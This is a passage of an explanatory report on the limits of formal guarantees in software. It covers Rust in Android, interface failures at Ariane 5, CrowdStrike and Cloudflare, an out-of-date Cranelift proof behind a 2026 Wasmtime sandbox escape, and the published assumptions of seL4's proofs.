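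Scudo is not on every Android device. In November 2025, Google was still trying to make it mandatory for other phone makers, and Google rates vulnerabilities as though a device might lack it. Vander Stoep writes that the flaw never reached a public release, but both public records list Android 16 as affected.

### What the guarantee is for if it can fail

Vander Stoep raises this question about the near miss and answers that memory errors are far rarer in Rust. That is true even if the actual reduction is well below a thousandfold. Having fewer memory errors also makes other defences more effective, because attackers often combine several such errors to get past them. When a memory error occurs, engineers can start by checking the unsafe blocks, which make up about 4 percent of the Rust code.

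Plenty of risk remains outside the guarantee. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities, according to *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). The worst let an attacker run code remotely without any action by the user.

Google appears to have understood that memory safety does not guarantee security in general. Its engineers kept Scudo, the hardened allocator, and Vander Stoep calls memory-safe languages only one part of a wider strategy. He also suggests that, as the code gets safer, Google might "reclaim" some of the performance it gave up for security. Some older defences may no longer justify the slowdown they cause, but Scudo would be a poor one to drop first, because it made the CrabbyAVIF flaw harmless and also protects Android's remaining C and C++ code.

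## Data that passed its checks: Ariane 5, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Android's engineers use Rust's type checker to prevent memory errors inside a program. Engineers can also use types to specify the form of the data that two components exchange, such as a 64-bit number or a list of names. This specification is called a typed interface, and a checker enforces it either when engineers build the software or when the data arrives. AI agents now call software tools through typed interfaces.

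The type check does not cover what the data means. If one program sends a temperature in Fahrenheit and another reads it as Celsius, the types match because both are numbers. The receiver may also be unable to handle some values that the type allows. Let T be the set of values the type allows, S the values the sender produces, and R the values the receiver can handle. The checker establishes that S lies within T, but the system requires S to lie within R. If T includes values outside R, the system works only as long as the sender never produces one of them, which can remain true for years until someone changes the sender.

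### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), attributes the failure to software that tried to store a number in a space too small for it.

Ariane 5 measured its motion with two identical inertial units, one active and one on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before launch and computed the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software held this value as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value grew too large, the conversion raised an error, and the unit's processor shut down, as its specification required after any error.

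The standby unit had failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart. The alignment software had no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. It kept running because Ariane 4 had once needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown. It would have stopped about ten seconds after the failure.

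Engineers had looked for this kind of error by examining every operation that could raise an exception, and they found seven variables at risk. To keep the processor's workload below a target of 80 percent, they protected only four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

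That was true for Ariane 4, because the bias could not come near the limit while the alignment software was running. But Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. If the bias grew in proportion, even a fourfold margin on Ariane 4 would have been too small.

A formal range analysis would have produced a statement such as "for every Ariane 4 flight path, the horizontal bias stays below 32,768 while the alignment software runs", and anyone who read it would have seen that it did not cover Ariane 5. The engineers searched exhaustively for risky operations, but their argument about the bias was much less rigorous. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to work out how large the unprotected variables could get, and the source code contained no explanation for leaving them unprotected. The claim that the bias would stay in range was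 therefore an engineering judgement rather than a formal guarantee.

The project relied on it. Partners at several contractual levels decided together which variables to protect, and they agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the inertial unit's specification. In 1992 they decided to use simulated inertial units in the full-flight tests, partly because they considered the real ones fully qualified. The board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for the new rocket. This is close to false assurance, except that the narrower claim rested on an argument rather than a proof.

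### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs partly in the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that made Windows crash, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a September 2024 congressional hearing, includes an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

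The update was a file of detection rules, not code. Each rule gives patterns to match against a fixed set of fields that describe what the computer is doing. In February 2024, CrowdStrike had added a type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the code in Falcon's sensor, the part installed on customers' machines, supplied only 20 values.

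Before each release, a program called the Content Validator compared the rules with the definition, so it assumed there would be 21 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field, including the rules in CrowdStrike's automated tests and the four it released in March and April. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to inspect the missing value.

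One of the two new rules in July had a real pattern in that field. The sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, treated whatever came next in memory as an address, and tried to read from it. Since this happened inside the kernel, the whole machine crashed. The sensor was written in C++. Rust would have prevented the bad read by panicking, but a panic inside a kernel can also crash the machine.

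CrowdStrike's validator checked that a file matched its definition, but customers needed the sensor on their machines to be able to process the file. Nobody had proved that the first property implied the second. The validator was an ordinary one with no formal guarantee, and it was unsound for the property customers needed.

There is unusually direct evidence that people relied on the check. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the July rules on the basis of a stress test in March, earlier successful releases, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security under oath that testing of these updates "was reliant on validators" and that the faulty file had "tested as clean or good". New rules went to every customer at once, whereas new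 versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The validator's record helps explain this trust. Meyers said that it had been in place for more than a decade and that the company released 10 to 12 updates a day, or about 40,000 in ten years. If none of them had caused a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3/n, where n is the number of updates, or about one in 13,000. At 11 updates a day, that still allows a crash about every three years. The bound also assumes that new updates resemble old ones, which was not true of an update with a pattern in a field that no earlier rule had used.

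CrowdStrike had other reasons besides trust in the validator for releasing the rules everywhere at once. Meyers said that the company had not treated these files as code because they were "strictly configuration information", and that it needed to keep up with threats that can change from minute to minute.

Shareholders later sued, alleging that CrowdStrike had concealed inadequate testing. The chief executive, George Kurtz, had reportedly described the software as "validated, tested and certified" (Australian Computer Society, *CrowdStrike lawsuit over global outage dismissed*). A judge dismissed the case in January 2026, finding that the shareholders had not plausibly alleged that many of the company's statements were materially false or that it had intended to defraud anyone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The ruling does not settle whether engineers trusted the validator too much.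 Microsoft had certified the sensor, but its tests used the rule files that existed at the time, so they could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

### Cloudflare

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare, which filters out attacks and speeds up delivery. At 11:28 UTC on 18 November 2025, visitors to those sites began to see error pages. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025), the company's chief executive, calls the incident Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

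Part of Cloudflare's software scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. It uses about 60 features, or traits of a request, which it reads from a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. At 11:05, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of a second, underlying set of tables. The query asked for a table's columns without specifying which database it meant, so it began returning duplicates from the second set. The file grew to more than 200 features, but the scoring software had reserved memory for only 200. Prince says the file doubled in size, though going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple it.

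The permission change reached the database servers gradually, so at first some of the files were good and others bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, written in Rust. A Rust operation that can fail usually returns a `Result`, which contains either a value or an error. The compiler rejects code that uses the value as though no error were possible, but the programmer decides what to do about the error. Both of these lines, simplified and with invented names, pass the type checker:

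```rust
let features = load(file).unwrap();
let features = load(file).unwrap_or(previous);
```

If loading fails, the first line panics, while the second continues with the previous list. Cloudflare's programmers had used `unwrap()`, so the oversized file caused a panic. The proxy then returned an error for all traffic that depended on bot scoring.

The failure spread to other services. Most users could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because Turnstile, the test for human visitors on the login page, would not load. Many people could not sign in to company applications protected by Access, another Cloudflare service. Customers on the older proxy saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away real people.

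Rust's type checker formally guaranteed that the code could not use the list of features without acknowledging a possible error, and that guarantee held. But Cloudflare needed traffic to keep flowing when the file was bad, and no type expressed that property. The limit of 200 features was an ordinary run-time check, and it detected the bad file. On Ariane 5, the software had likewise detected an error and stopped. In both cases the spare copies did not help because they ran the same code on much the same data.

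There is little sign that anyone at Cloudflare expected too much of Rust. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) attributes the outage to "code that assumed inputs would always be valid", and afterwards the company began to treat its own configuration files with the same suspicion as files from users. This suggests that engineers had trusted the feature file because it came from inside the company, not because a type checker had approved the code that read it.

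A second outage, on 5 December, better illustrates the type checker's value. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers had switched off a set of test rules, and the older proxy then tried to use a result that did not exist. The faulty code was in Lua, which does not check types in advance, and the mistake had been there for years. The Rust version did not contain it, and Cloudflare notes that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error.

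### What a stricter interface would have caught

In each of the three main cases, someone could have compared the data with the receiver's limit before anything failed:

| Case | What arrived | Receiver's limit | Earliest useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | a horizontal bias above 32,767 | 32,767 | once engineers knew the planned flight path |
| CrowdStrike | a pattern for field 21 | 20 fields | when engineers compiled the sensor |
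| Cloudflare, November | more than 200 features | 200 features | after the query ran, before the file went out |

CrowdStrike's mismatch was the easiest to catch, because both numbers were in the company's own source files. On the day of the outage, its engineers wrote a check that compares the two numbers whenever they compile the sensor, and it went into use eight days later. The check also confirmed that no other type of rule had the wrong number of input fields. It takes almost no effort and gives a small formal guarantee, which covers every type of rule but only the number of input fields.

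CrowdStrike also made the sensor check each list position before reading it, and the company now tests every field with a non-wildcard pattern. As a stopgap, the validator accepted only wildcards in the 21st field, so nobody could use that field until customers had a corrected sensor. New rules now go out in stages, and customers can choose when to receive them. This slows delivery, and Meyers warned that customers who wait will lack the latest threat information.

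No compiler could have determined how many rows a future query at Cloudflare would return. A programmer can define a type for "a list of at most 200 features", but the program still has to check the length when the file arrives, and someone has to decide what happens if the file is too long. According to Cloudflare, its software now keeps using the last good configuration. If there is none, each product follows a preset rule, either letting traffic through with reduced protection or blocking it. Bot scoring lets traffic through, which is better than an outage for most websites, but an attacker who could make the scoring fail would get past it.

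Cloudflare also now releases most configuration changes gradually, and it has banned `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. AI reviewers flag code that seems to break the rules, which then needs a further manual review. The company writes that, under these rules, its reviewers would have rejected the code behind both outages. That is plausible for the line that panicked, but the ban does not ensure that the replacement code will be better. A programmer could obey it by passing the error along until the proxy returns an error page, and visitors would see the same thing as before.

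A more precise type could have caught a later mistake at Cloudflare. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up task, introduced as part of the company's programme to make changes safer after the November outage. The task was meant to find customers' address blocks awaiting deletion, but its request included the flag `pending_delete` without a value. The server treated the flag as text, read the missing value as an empty string and returned every block, and the task began deleting them all. About 1,100 blocks went offline before an engineer stopped it, and the incident lasted just over six hours. An interface that required the flag to be true or false would have rejected the request, and Cloudflare plans to make the interface stricter.

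The inertial unit's specification could have stated the limit on horizontal bias as a condition of use. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought this would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's new flight path. No type checker could have worked out that flight path, but ground tests with simulated acceleration signals would also have revealed the conflict. The board recommended adding flight-path data to specifications and listing every hidden assumption about the size of values. It also wanted reviewers to "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". Protecting the last three variables would have used scarce processor time, but switching off the alignment software after lift-off, the board's first recommendation, would have saved some.

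A stricter type on the link to the main computer could have kept the computer from reading diagnostic data as flight data, but it would not have saved the rocket, because both inertial units had shut down and the computer had no correct data to steer by. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. Those estimates may be wrong, as the bot scores from Cloudflare's older proxy were, so the receiver still needs a way to detect when they are unreliable.

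## A WebAssembly sandbox whose proof had fallen out of date

A sandbox has to contain a program that might be hostile, whereas a typed interface guards against mismatches between cooperating components. WebAssembly (Wasm) is a common format for sandboxed programs, and a bug in the compiler that turns Wasm into machine code can let a program escape. Researchers had formally verified part of Cranelift, the compiler used by the Wasm engine Wasmtime. In April 2026, Wasmtime's maintainers announced a sandbox escape caused by a bug in the verified part, in code that was newer than the proof.

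### How WebAssembly confines a program

Developers write a program in a language such as C or Rust and compile it to Wasm. An engine such as Wasmtime then compiles the Wasm for the host machine's processor. Wasm began in web browsers, but Cloudflare, Fastly and others also use it to run customers' code on their servers. They can run programs from different customers in a single operating-system process, which makes each program faster to start but leaves little except the Wasm sandbox to isolate them from one another.

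The engine gives each program a private memory, a block of bytes numbered from 0. A Wasm instruction can refer to a position in that block but never to an address in the host's memory. To read 8 bytes at position i, the machine code checks that i + 8 is no larger than the length of the block and then reads from base + i, where base is the block's starting address. In a block of 65,536 bytes, a read at position 65,530 would end at 65,538, so the check fails and the program stops. When positions have only 32 bits, the engine can often leave out the explicit check. Instead, it reserves a large unused range of addresses around the block, and any access there makes the processor raise an error.

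The compiler inserts the checks early, and every later stage has to preserve their effect. Wasmtime is written in Rust, but Rust's guarantee covers the compiler's own use of memory, not the machine code the compiler produces.

VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection*, describe how a small slip in Cranelift broke the sandbox in 2023 on x86-64, the processor type in most PCs and servers. Suppose a program reads at position 8x, where x is a 32-bit number. Wasm keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the product, so the correct address is

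base + (8x mod 2³²).

Cranelift's machine code kept the extra bits and read from base + 8x. If x is 2³¹, 8x is 2³⁴, which Wasm's rules reduce to 0. The machine code instead read from an address about 17 billion bytes past the start of the program's memory. The bug, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, let a program silently read and write memory between 6 and 34 GB away from its own.

### Checking the compiler's rules with a solver

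The 2023 mistake was in instruction selection, the stage where Cranelift turns its intermediate instructions into instructions for a particular processor. Engineers write this stage as a long list of rules, each with a pattern and a replacement. Simple rules replace an intermediate addition with the processor's own addition instruction. It is easier to make mistakes in rules that merge several operations into one faster instruction or treat 8-bit and 64-bit numbers differently.

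VanHattum and colleagues built a tool called Crocus that checks the rules one at a time. An engineer first writes down what each term in a rule means. Crocus then translates the pattern and the replacement into formulas and uses an automatic solver to search for an input on which they give different results. If the solver proves none exists, the rule preserves meaning for every input. If the solver finds one, Crocus prints it. For the 2023 rule, it found one in less than a second.

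Crocus also checks whether a rule can apply to at least one input, since a rule that never applies would pass the first test trivially. An extra check for rules that match only a single set of inputs found three that never applied in practice. They were harmless, but the optimisations engineers had written went unused.

The first round of verification covered 98 rules for integer operations on Arm processors. The solver verified 93 of them for at least one integer size and timed out on the other five. Besides the 2023 escape, Crocus reproduced two older bugs and found a new one in another x86-64 rule, though Cranelift's engineers judged that nothing could trigger it in practice. Cranelift used 253 different rules to compile Wasm's standard test suite, and Crocus had verified only 50 of them, or 19.8 percent. Crocus also could not describe reading from memory or halting on an error.

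*Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called Arrival that goes much further, following whole chains of rules from the intermediate instruction to the final machine instructions. Arrival takes most of its machine-instruction definitions from Arm's machine-readable specification, so fewer of them depend on someone copying a manual correctly. For memory, it records the address and size of each read or write before and after translation and requires them to match, rather than representing every byte.

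Arrival verified 10,807 cases, each a chain of rules applied to numbers of particular sizes, and timed out on 27. All but 439 of the verified cases involve memory. The results cover nearly all the Arm rules that Wasm's original instruction set can reach. They don't cover vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, or control flow such as jumps and calls. They also exclude Cranelift's general optimiser, which runs before instruction selection and may produce combinations that the verified chains don't include.

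Arrival also found a bug in a division rule that Crocus had verified. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, −128 divided by −1 should be 128, but the largest value is 127, so the program is supposed to halt. Cranelift's code tested for −128 by subtracting 1 and checking for an overflow. It did the subtraction in 32 bits, where −129 fits, so there was no overflow and the program continued with a wrong answer. Crocus missed the bug because it relied on a handwritten description of the overflow test that did not reflect the mistake. The bug did not threaten the Wasm sandbox, because Wasm has no integers smaller than 32 bits, but it could affect other software that uses Cranelift. VanHattum and colleagues had written in 2024 that they knew of no bug found by other means in a rule Crocus had verified, and Arrival found this one about a year later.

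### Eleven flaws in three weeks

In March 2026 Wasmtime's maintainers began using language models to search the engine for security flaws. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) describes their system, in which several AI agents looked for flaws in the source code and then tried to confirm each one with a working exploit or test case. The maintainers concentrated on the code that generates machine instructions and on the parts of the runtime that use unsafe Rust. They found 11 security flaws in three weeks, with fewer after the first week and none after the second.

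On 9 April the maintainers released fixes and published 12 advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. A user had found one of the flaws during ordinary use. Two of the other 11 were critical sandbox escapes, which doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. Neither escape affected Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common choice in production.

One of the two escapes came from a Cranelift rule for Arm processors. The rule covered reads from an address computed by shifting an index left by a constant number of bits and adding it to a base. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), the compiler checked the size of the shift incorrectly, so it sometimes applied the rule when it shouldn't have.

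This made Cranelift compute one address in two ways. The bounds check worked properly on the correctly computed address, but the read used an address computed with the faulty rule. In some cases the correct calculation wrapped round to a small number, which passed the check, and the read then went to an address much further away. A hostile program could use this to read or write anywhere in the host's memory.

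The flaw needed an unusual combination of settings. The host had to use Cranelift on Arm and allow Wasm programs to have memories with 64-bit positions, which Wasmtime does by default. It also had to have protections against the Spectre attack switched off. These are on by default, according to the copy of the advisory in JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, so a host with default settings was safe. But an operator could switch them off unintentionally, because they go off automatically with the setting that lets the engine rely on processor errors to catch bad accesses. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency had recorded no exploitation as of 13 April, though it rated the potential technical impact as "total".

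### A sound method and an outdated claim

The faulty code had entered Wasmtime in version 32.0.0, and nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes. When the maintainers did update it, verification flagged the same bug that the language models had found. This is good evidence for the method. A rule that reads from the wrong address violates the condition Arrival was built to check, and the solver detected the violation without being given its location.

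Wasmtime starts a new release branch on the 5th of each month, according to its *Release Process*, so version 32.0.0 must date from around April 2025. The faulty rule was therefore about six months old when McLoughlin and colleagues published their results, and about a year old when anyone noticed it. Their theorem was still true, but by the time it was published it described a version of the compiler that up-to-date users no longer ran.

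The April announcement's list of Wasmtime's security practices nevertheless includes the claim that its "Cranelift code generator has been formally verified". This claim would be too broad even if the proof were up to date. The verification described in the two papers did not cover the optimiser or the stage that assigns values to processor registers, both of which are part of code generation. It also left out the x86-64 rules that most production systems had used, apart from a few that Crocus checked for known bugs. Readers would have known what they could rely on if the claim had named the stage, the processor and the version.

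Further down, the same announcement describes the verified part more accurately and explains that the formal model was out of date, so it would be unfair to accuse the maintainers of hiding the gap. There is also little sign that they had dropped other precautions because of the proof. They lacked continuous fuzzing on Arm, the one processor with verified rules, but they say this is because OSS-Fuzz, the Google service they depend on, doesn't offer Arm machines. VanHattum and colleagues had chosen Arm partly because its rules had been tested less than those for x86-64. The verification was meant to make up for this weak testing, so when it fell behind, the Arm rules had neither thorough testing nor up-to-date verification.

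### What a current proof would have missed

Ten of the 11 flaws that the language models found were outside the verified rules altogether:

| Where the flaw was | Number | Possible effects | Severity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch, a second compiler | 4 | sandbox escape, host crash, incorrect return value, data leak | 9.0, 6.1, 5.9, 2.3 |
| Passing text between components | 3 | reads or writes out of bounds, host crash | 6.9, 6.1, 5.9 |
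| Other runtime code | 2 | host crash, data leak between programs | 5.6, 2.3 |
| Cranelift on x86-64 | 1 | crash, or an out-of-bounds read whose result goes unused | 4.1 |

Winch is a newer compiler that users have to select themselves. Its critical flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026), resembles the Cranelift bug of 2023. Winch kept a 32-bit position in a 64-bit register and assumed that the upper half was zero, which wasn't always true. An exploit on Arm could reach addresses from 32 KB before to about 4 GB after the start of the program's memory, and variants might have reached any address in the process. A solver could in principle catch this kind of mistake too, but the verification work covered Cranelift, and its proofs don't apply to Winch.

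Ordinary testing might have caught the three text-handling flaws, which arose when one Wasm component passed text to another and the engine converted it between encodings. The maintainers had fuzzed this code only with valid text, and they think that fuzzing with invalid text could conceivably have exposed all three. It would have taken much less work than a proof.

The x86-64 flaw is the closest to what Arrival checks, since it was in how Cranelift handled a vector instruction. Covering it would have required extending the tool to both vector instructions and x86-64. When McLoughlin and colleagues wrote their paper, Intel had promised a machine-readable specification like Arm's but had not yet released it.

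If all 11 flaws carried the same risk, an up-to-date proof would have removed a share s = 1/11 of the total risk, and by the first section's formula a rise of only 10 percent in the remaining risk would have cancelled the benefit. Counting only the critical escapes, the share is one half, and the remaining risk would have had to double to cancel the benefit. Neither figure is a good estimate. Cranelift is the default compiler and Winch is not, but the Cranelift escape required someone to switch off a default protection. The count also leaves out bugs that verification and fuzzing had already removed from the code they covered.

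The search with language models covered far more of Wasmtime than the proof did and found more flaws. But unlike a completed check of the Arm rules, it could not show that none were left.

### Running the proof on every change

Arrival was the third effort to verify this sandbox that fell behind the code. VeriWasm, a 2021 tool, examined the compiled machine code of individual programs to confirm that they stayed in their own memory. After the 2023 escape, Cranelift's engineers tried to adapt VeriWasm to the current compiler and concluded that the job was too big. Lib.rs' *VeriWasm* (2021) lists no version after October 2021.

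In the second effort, Cranelift's engineers built an experimental feature called proof-carrying code in late 2023. The compiler attached facts about memory to the values in a program, so that a checker could confirm after translation that each access was valid. Had it worked fully, the sandbox's safety would no longer have depended on the optimiser or instruction selection being correct. It basically worked for memories with a fixed layout but never for those whose layout could change. Then Chris Fallin, the engineer responsible, had to work on other things. He wrote in *PCC* (cfallin, 2026) that the feature had "bit-rotted significantly" as the team added optimisations without updating it. The project deleted the code on 31 March 2026, nine days before it published the advisories.

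VanHattum and colleagues noted that engineers revise and add to the Cranelift compiler's rules, and they designed Crocus so that its definitions could be kept alongside the rules and updated with them. In September 2024 VanHattum, posting as avanhatt (2024), proposed moving Crocus into Wasmtime's main repository. Initial support arrived in the next month's release, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 26.0*. But Crocus could not reason about memory, and Arrival, which could, stayed in a separate repository.

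The obvious remedy is to run the verifier automatically on every rule change and reject any change that fails. This is more practical for Cranelift than for many verified systems because a solver does the proving, so nobody has to repair a proof by hand. With a limit of 60 seconds per case, McLoughlin and colleagues ran the verifier on all their cases in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. That left 55 cases undecided, compared with 27 under a four-hour limit. They suggested running the full set nightly or weekly and checking only the affected rules when someone proposes a change.

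Engineers would still have to define any terms in a new rule that the verifier doesn't know, and a wrong definition can hide a bug, as it did in the division example. The project would also need a policy for rules the solver can't decide before it times out. McLoughlin and colleagues report that the solver quickly found bugs they had planted in such rules, which is encouraging, but a timeout doesn't show whether a rule is correct. An automatic check would also need a list of exceptions for known gaps, or it would fail at them every time. Jang (2026), a user who ran Arrival in January 2026, reports in *The new rule verifier* that it stopped with an error at a rule for floating-point constants, where the Arrival paper had already reported a gap.

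VanHattum replied to Jang that the team was working to move Arrival into the main repository "this spring". In April the Bytecode Alliance promised to speed up the move, so that all changes to Cranelift's instruction-selection rules would be verified. It also plans to require a search with language models for every new feature at its highest level of support, and to look for a way to fuzz continuously on Arm.

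The plan's progress since then is unclear. In May, a user who wanted to verify code with jumps still referred to a separate Arrival repository and found no specifications there for branches, jumps or calls (Stanisic, *Control flow specs in Arrival*, 2026). There appears to be no public announcement that verification now runs on every change. By 21 November, Wasmtime had reached version 51.0.0 (FreshPorts, *libwasmtime*, 2023), eight major versions after the one the maintainers patched in April.

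## The seL4 kernel and its published assumptions

An operating system's kernel isolates programs from one another with help from the processor, and a single bug in the kernel can undo that isolation. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers have proved that its C code matches a specification and that the specification keeps programs apart. They also publish the proofs' assumptions. According to the project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the developers finished the first proof in 2009. But defects have turned up outside the proofs, including one, fixed in July 2026, that let a program crash even verified configurations.

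### What a kernel does

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where software can control all the hardware. Other programs run in user mode and must get memory, processor time and device access through the kernel. For each program, the kernel keeps page tables that translate the program's addresses into locations in physical memory. A program cannot reach a location missing from its page tables, and only the kernel can change the tables. But a program that causes the kernel to add a wrong entry can read or alter another program's data, even if the other program has no bugs.

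Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of faults. A microkernel keeps only the minimum code in privileged mode and runs device drivers, file systems and networking as ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

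seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token for one object, such as a block of memory, and it determines what the holder may do with that object. The kernel stores the tokens itself so that programs cannot forge them.

### The chain of proofs

seL4's specification describes what each kernel call does, without the details of how the C code does it. The largest proof, functional correctness, links the two. Engineers define when the memory of the C program corresponds to a state in the specification, and then prove for every kernel call:

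*If the two states correspond before the call, then whatever the C code does, the specification allows a step that ends in a corresponding state.*

The same holds, by repetition, for any sequence of calls, so the C code never does anything the specification forbids. This also rules out classes of errors such as buffer overflows.

The processor runs machine code rather than C, and a compiler could introduce errors in the translation. CompCert's developers dealt with this by proving a compiler correct. seL4's developers use the ordinary compiler GCC, then use separate tools to prove that the machine code it produced has the same meaning as the C code in the functional correctness proof. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, but Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the result only for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

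A kernel could also implement a bad specification perfectly. Researchers therefore proved that the specification enforces three security properties, which carry over to the code:

- integrity: a program cannot change data without permission
- confidentiality: a program cannot learn information without permission
- availability: a program cannot interfere with another's access to resources

The kernel's handling of memory shows how a design can make such a property provable. At start-up, seL4 gives all free memory to the first user program. A program that later needs the kernel to create an object has to supply the memory from its own share, so no program can exhaust the kernel's memory.

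These theorems hold only if the system is set up correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other, and that confidentiality holds only between "domains", groups of programs that take turns on a schedule. Until 2026 that schedule had to be compiled into the kernel and stay fixed for the life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, writes that this made the confidentiality guarantee hard to use. Its engineers implemented and verified a more flexible scheduler, which seL4 15.0.0 includes.

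The original functional correctness proof covered 8,500 lines of C. It took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and 200,000 lines of proof, about 24 per line of C. The proofs now run to well over a million lines. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting a system into modules reduces the effort, but a microkernel's parts depend on one another too much to be split this way. He thinks the proof took no more effort than traditional high-assurance software does, but that such effort is worthwhile only for code that many systems can reuse.

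### What the proofs assume or leave out

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out most of the conditions below, and Heiser adds the limit to a single core:

| Assumed or left out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm | this code enters and leaves the kernel and controls hardware directly |
| about 1,200 lines of boot code | the proofs start from the state that this code sets up |
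| management of caches and address translation | the processor may otherwise use out-of-date data |
| hardware | a faulty or tampered chip can break any property |
| devices with direct memory access | they can bypass the page tables |
| use of several processor cores | the proofs cover one core |

The assembly and boot code together come to roughly one line in eight of the kernel.

Direct memory access lets a device such as a network card write data straight into memory. The processor's page tables do not apply to these writes, so a hostile driver could make the card overwrite the kernel. Some machines have an IOMMU, which restricts the memory each device can reach. Heiser writes that seL4's isolation mechanisms, including the IOMMU, ensure that an untrusted driver cannot compromise the rest of the system. But according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified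 configurations takes the IOMMU into account, so the proofs apply only if someone verifies the driver as well.

The kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation, and the developers proved conditions that are supposed to make this harmless. No tool checks that the list of conditions is complete, which the Foundation openly acknowledges on its assumptions page: "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". The Foundation also considers an error in the proof checker possible but much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions in the page's table, which fits experience with other verified systems.

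Coverage also differs between processor types. After the proofs that Proofcraft finished in 2026, the main results for the standard single-core kernel are:

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | yes | yes | yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes, but fast path still in progress | yes | yes |
| Arm, 64-bit | yes | yes, since August 2026 | no |
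| x86-64 | yes, except the fast path | no | no |

The fast path is optimised code for common operations. Some configurations of a single processor type have fewer proofs than the table shows. On 32-bit Arm, for example, configurations with hardware support for virtual machines have only the functional correctness proof.

The mixed-criticality version of seL4 limits how much processor time each task can use, so that a car's brakes and its music player can share a chip. In March 2026 Heiser described this version as unverified and expected its verification to finish in 2027. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm. It is also working on a proof for a multicore design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

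seL4's guarantees can also become outdated. Its developers calculated an upper limit on how long each kernel operation takes on an older Arm processor, but the analysis went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. The developers have since redone it for open-source RISC-V processors.

### Defects inside and outside the proofs

At one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code would normally contain 10 to 30 bugs. The Foundation's page on the proofs reports no functional correctness defects in that code after more than 15 years of testing and use, but it reports defects in every class of unverified code. Comparing code within one kernel gives better evidence for verification than comparing seL4 with Linux, because much the same people wrote the verified and unverified parts. The comparison still isn't a clean experiment, because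 the unverified parts include some of the hardest things to get right, such as hardware interfaces and multicore operation.

The project's release notes give examples. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* covers a crash on multicore Arm systems, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) a crash on x86, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) three more security defects:

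| Version with the fix | Affected configuration | What could happen | Covered by proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|
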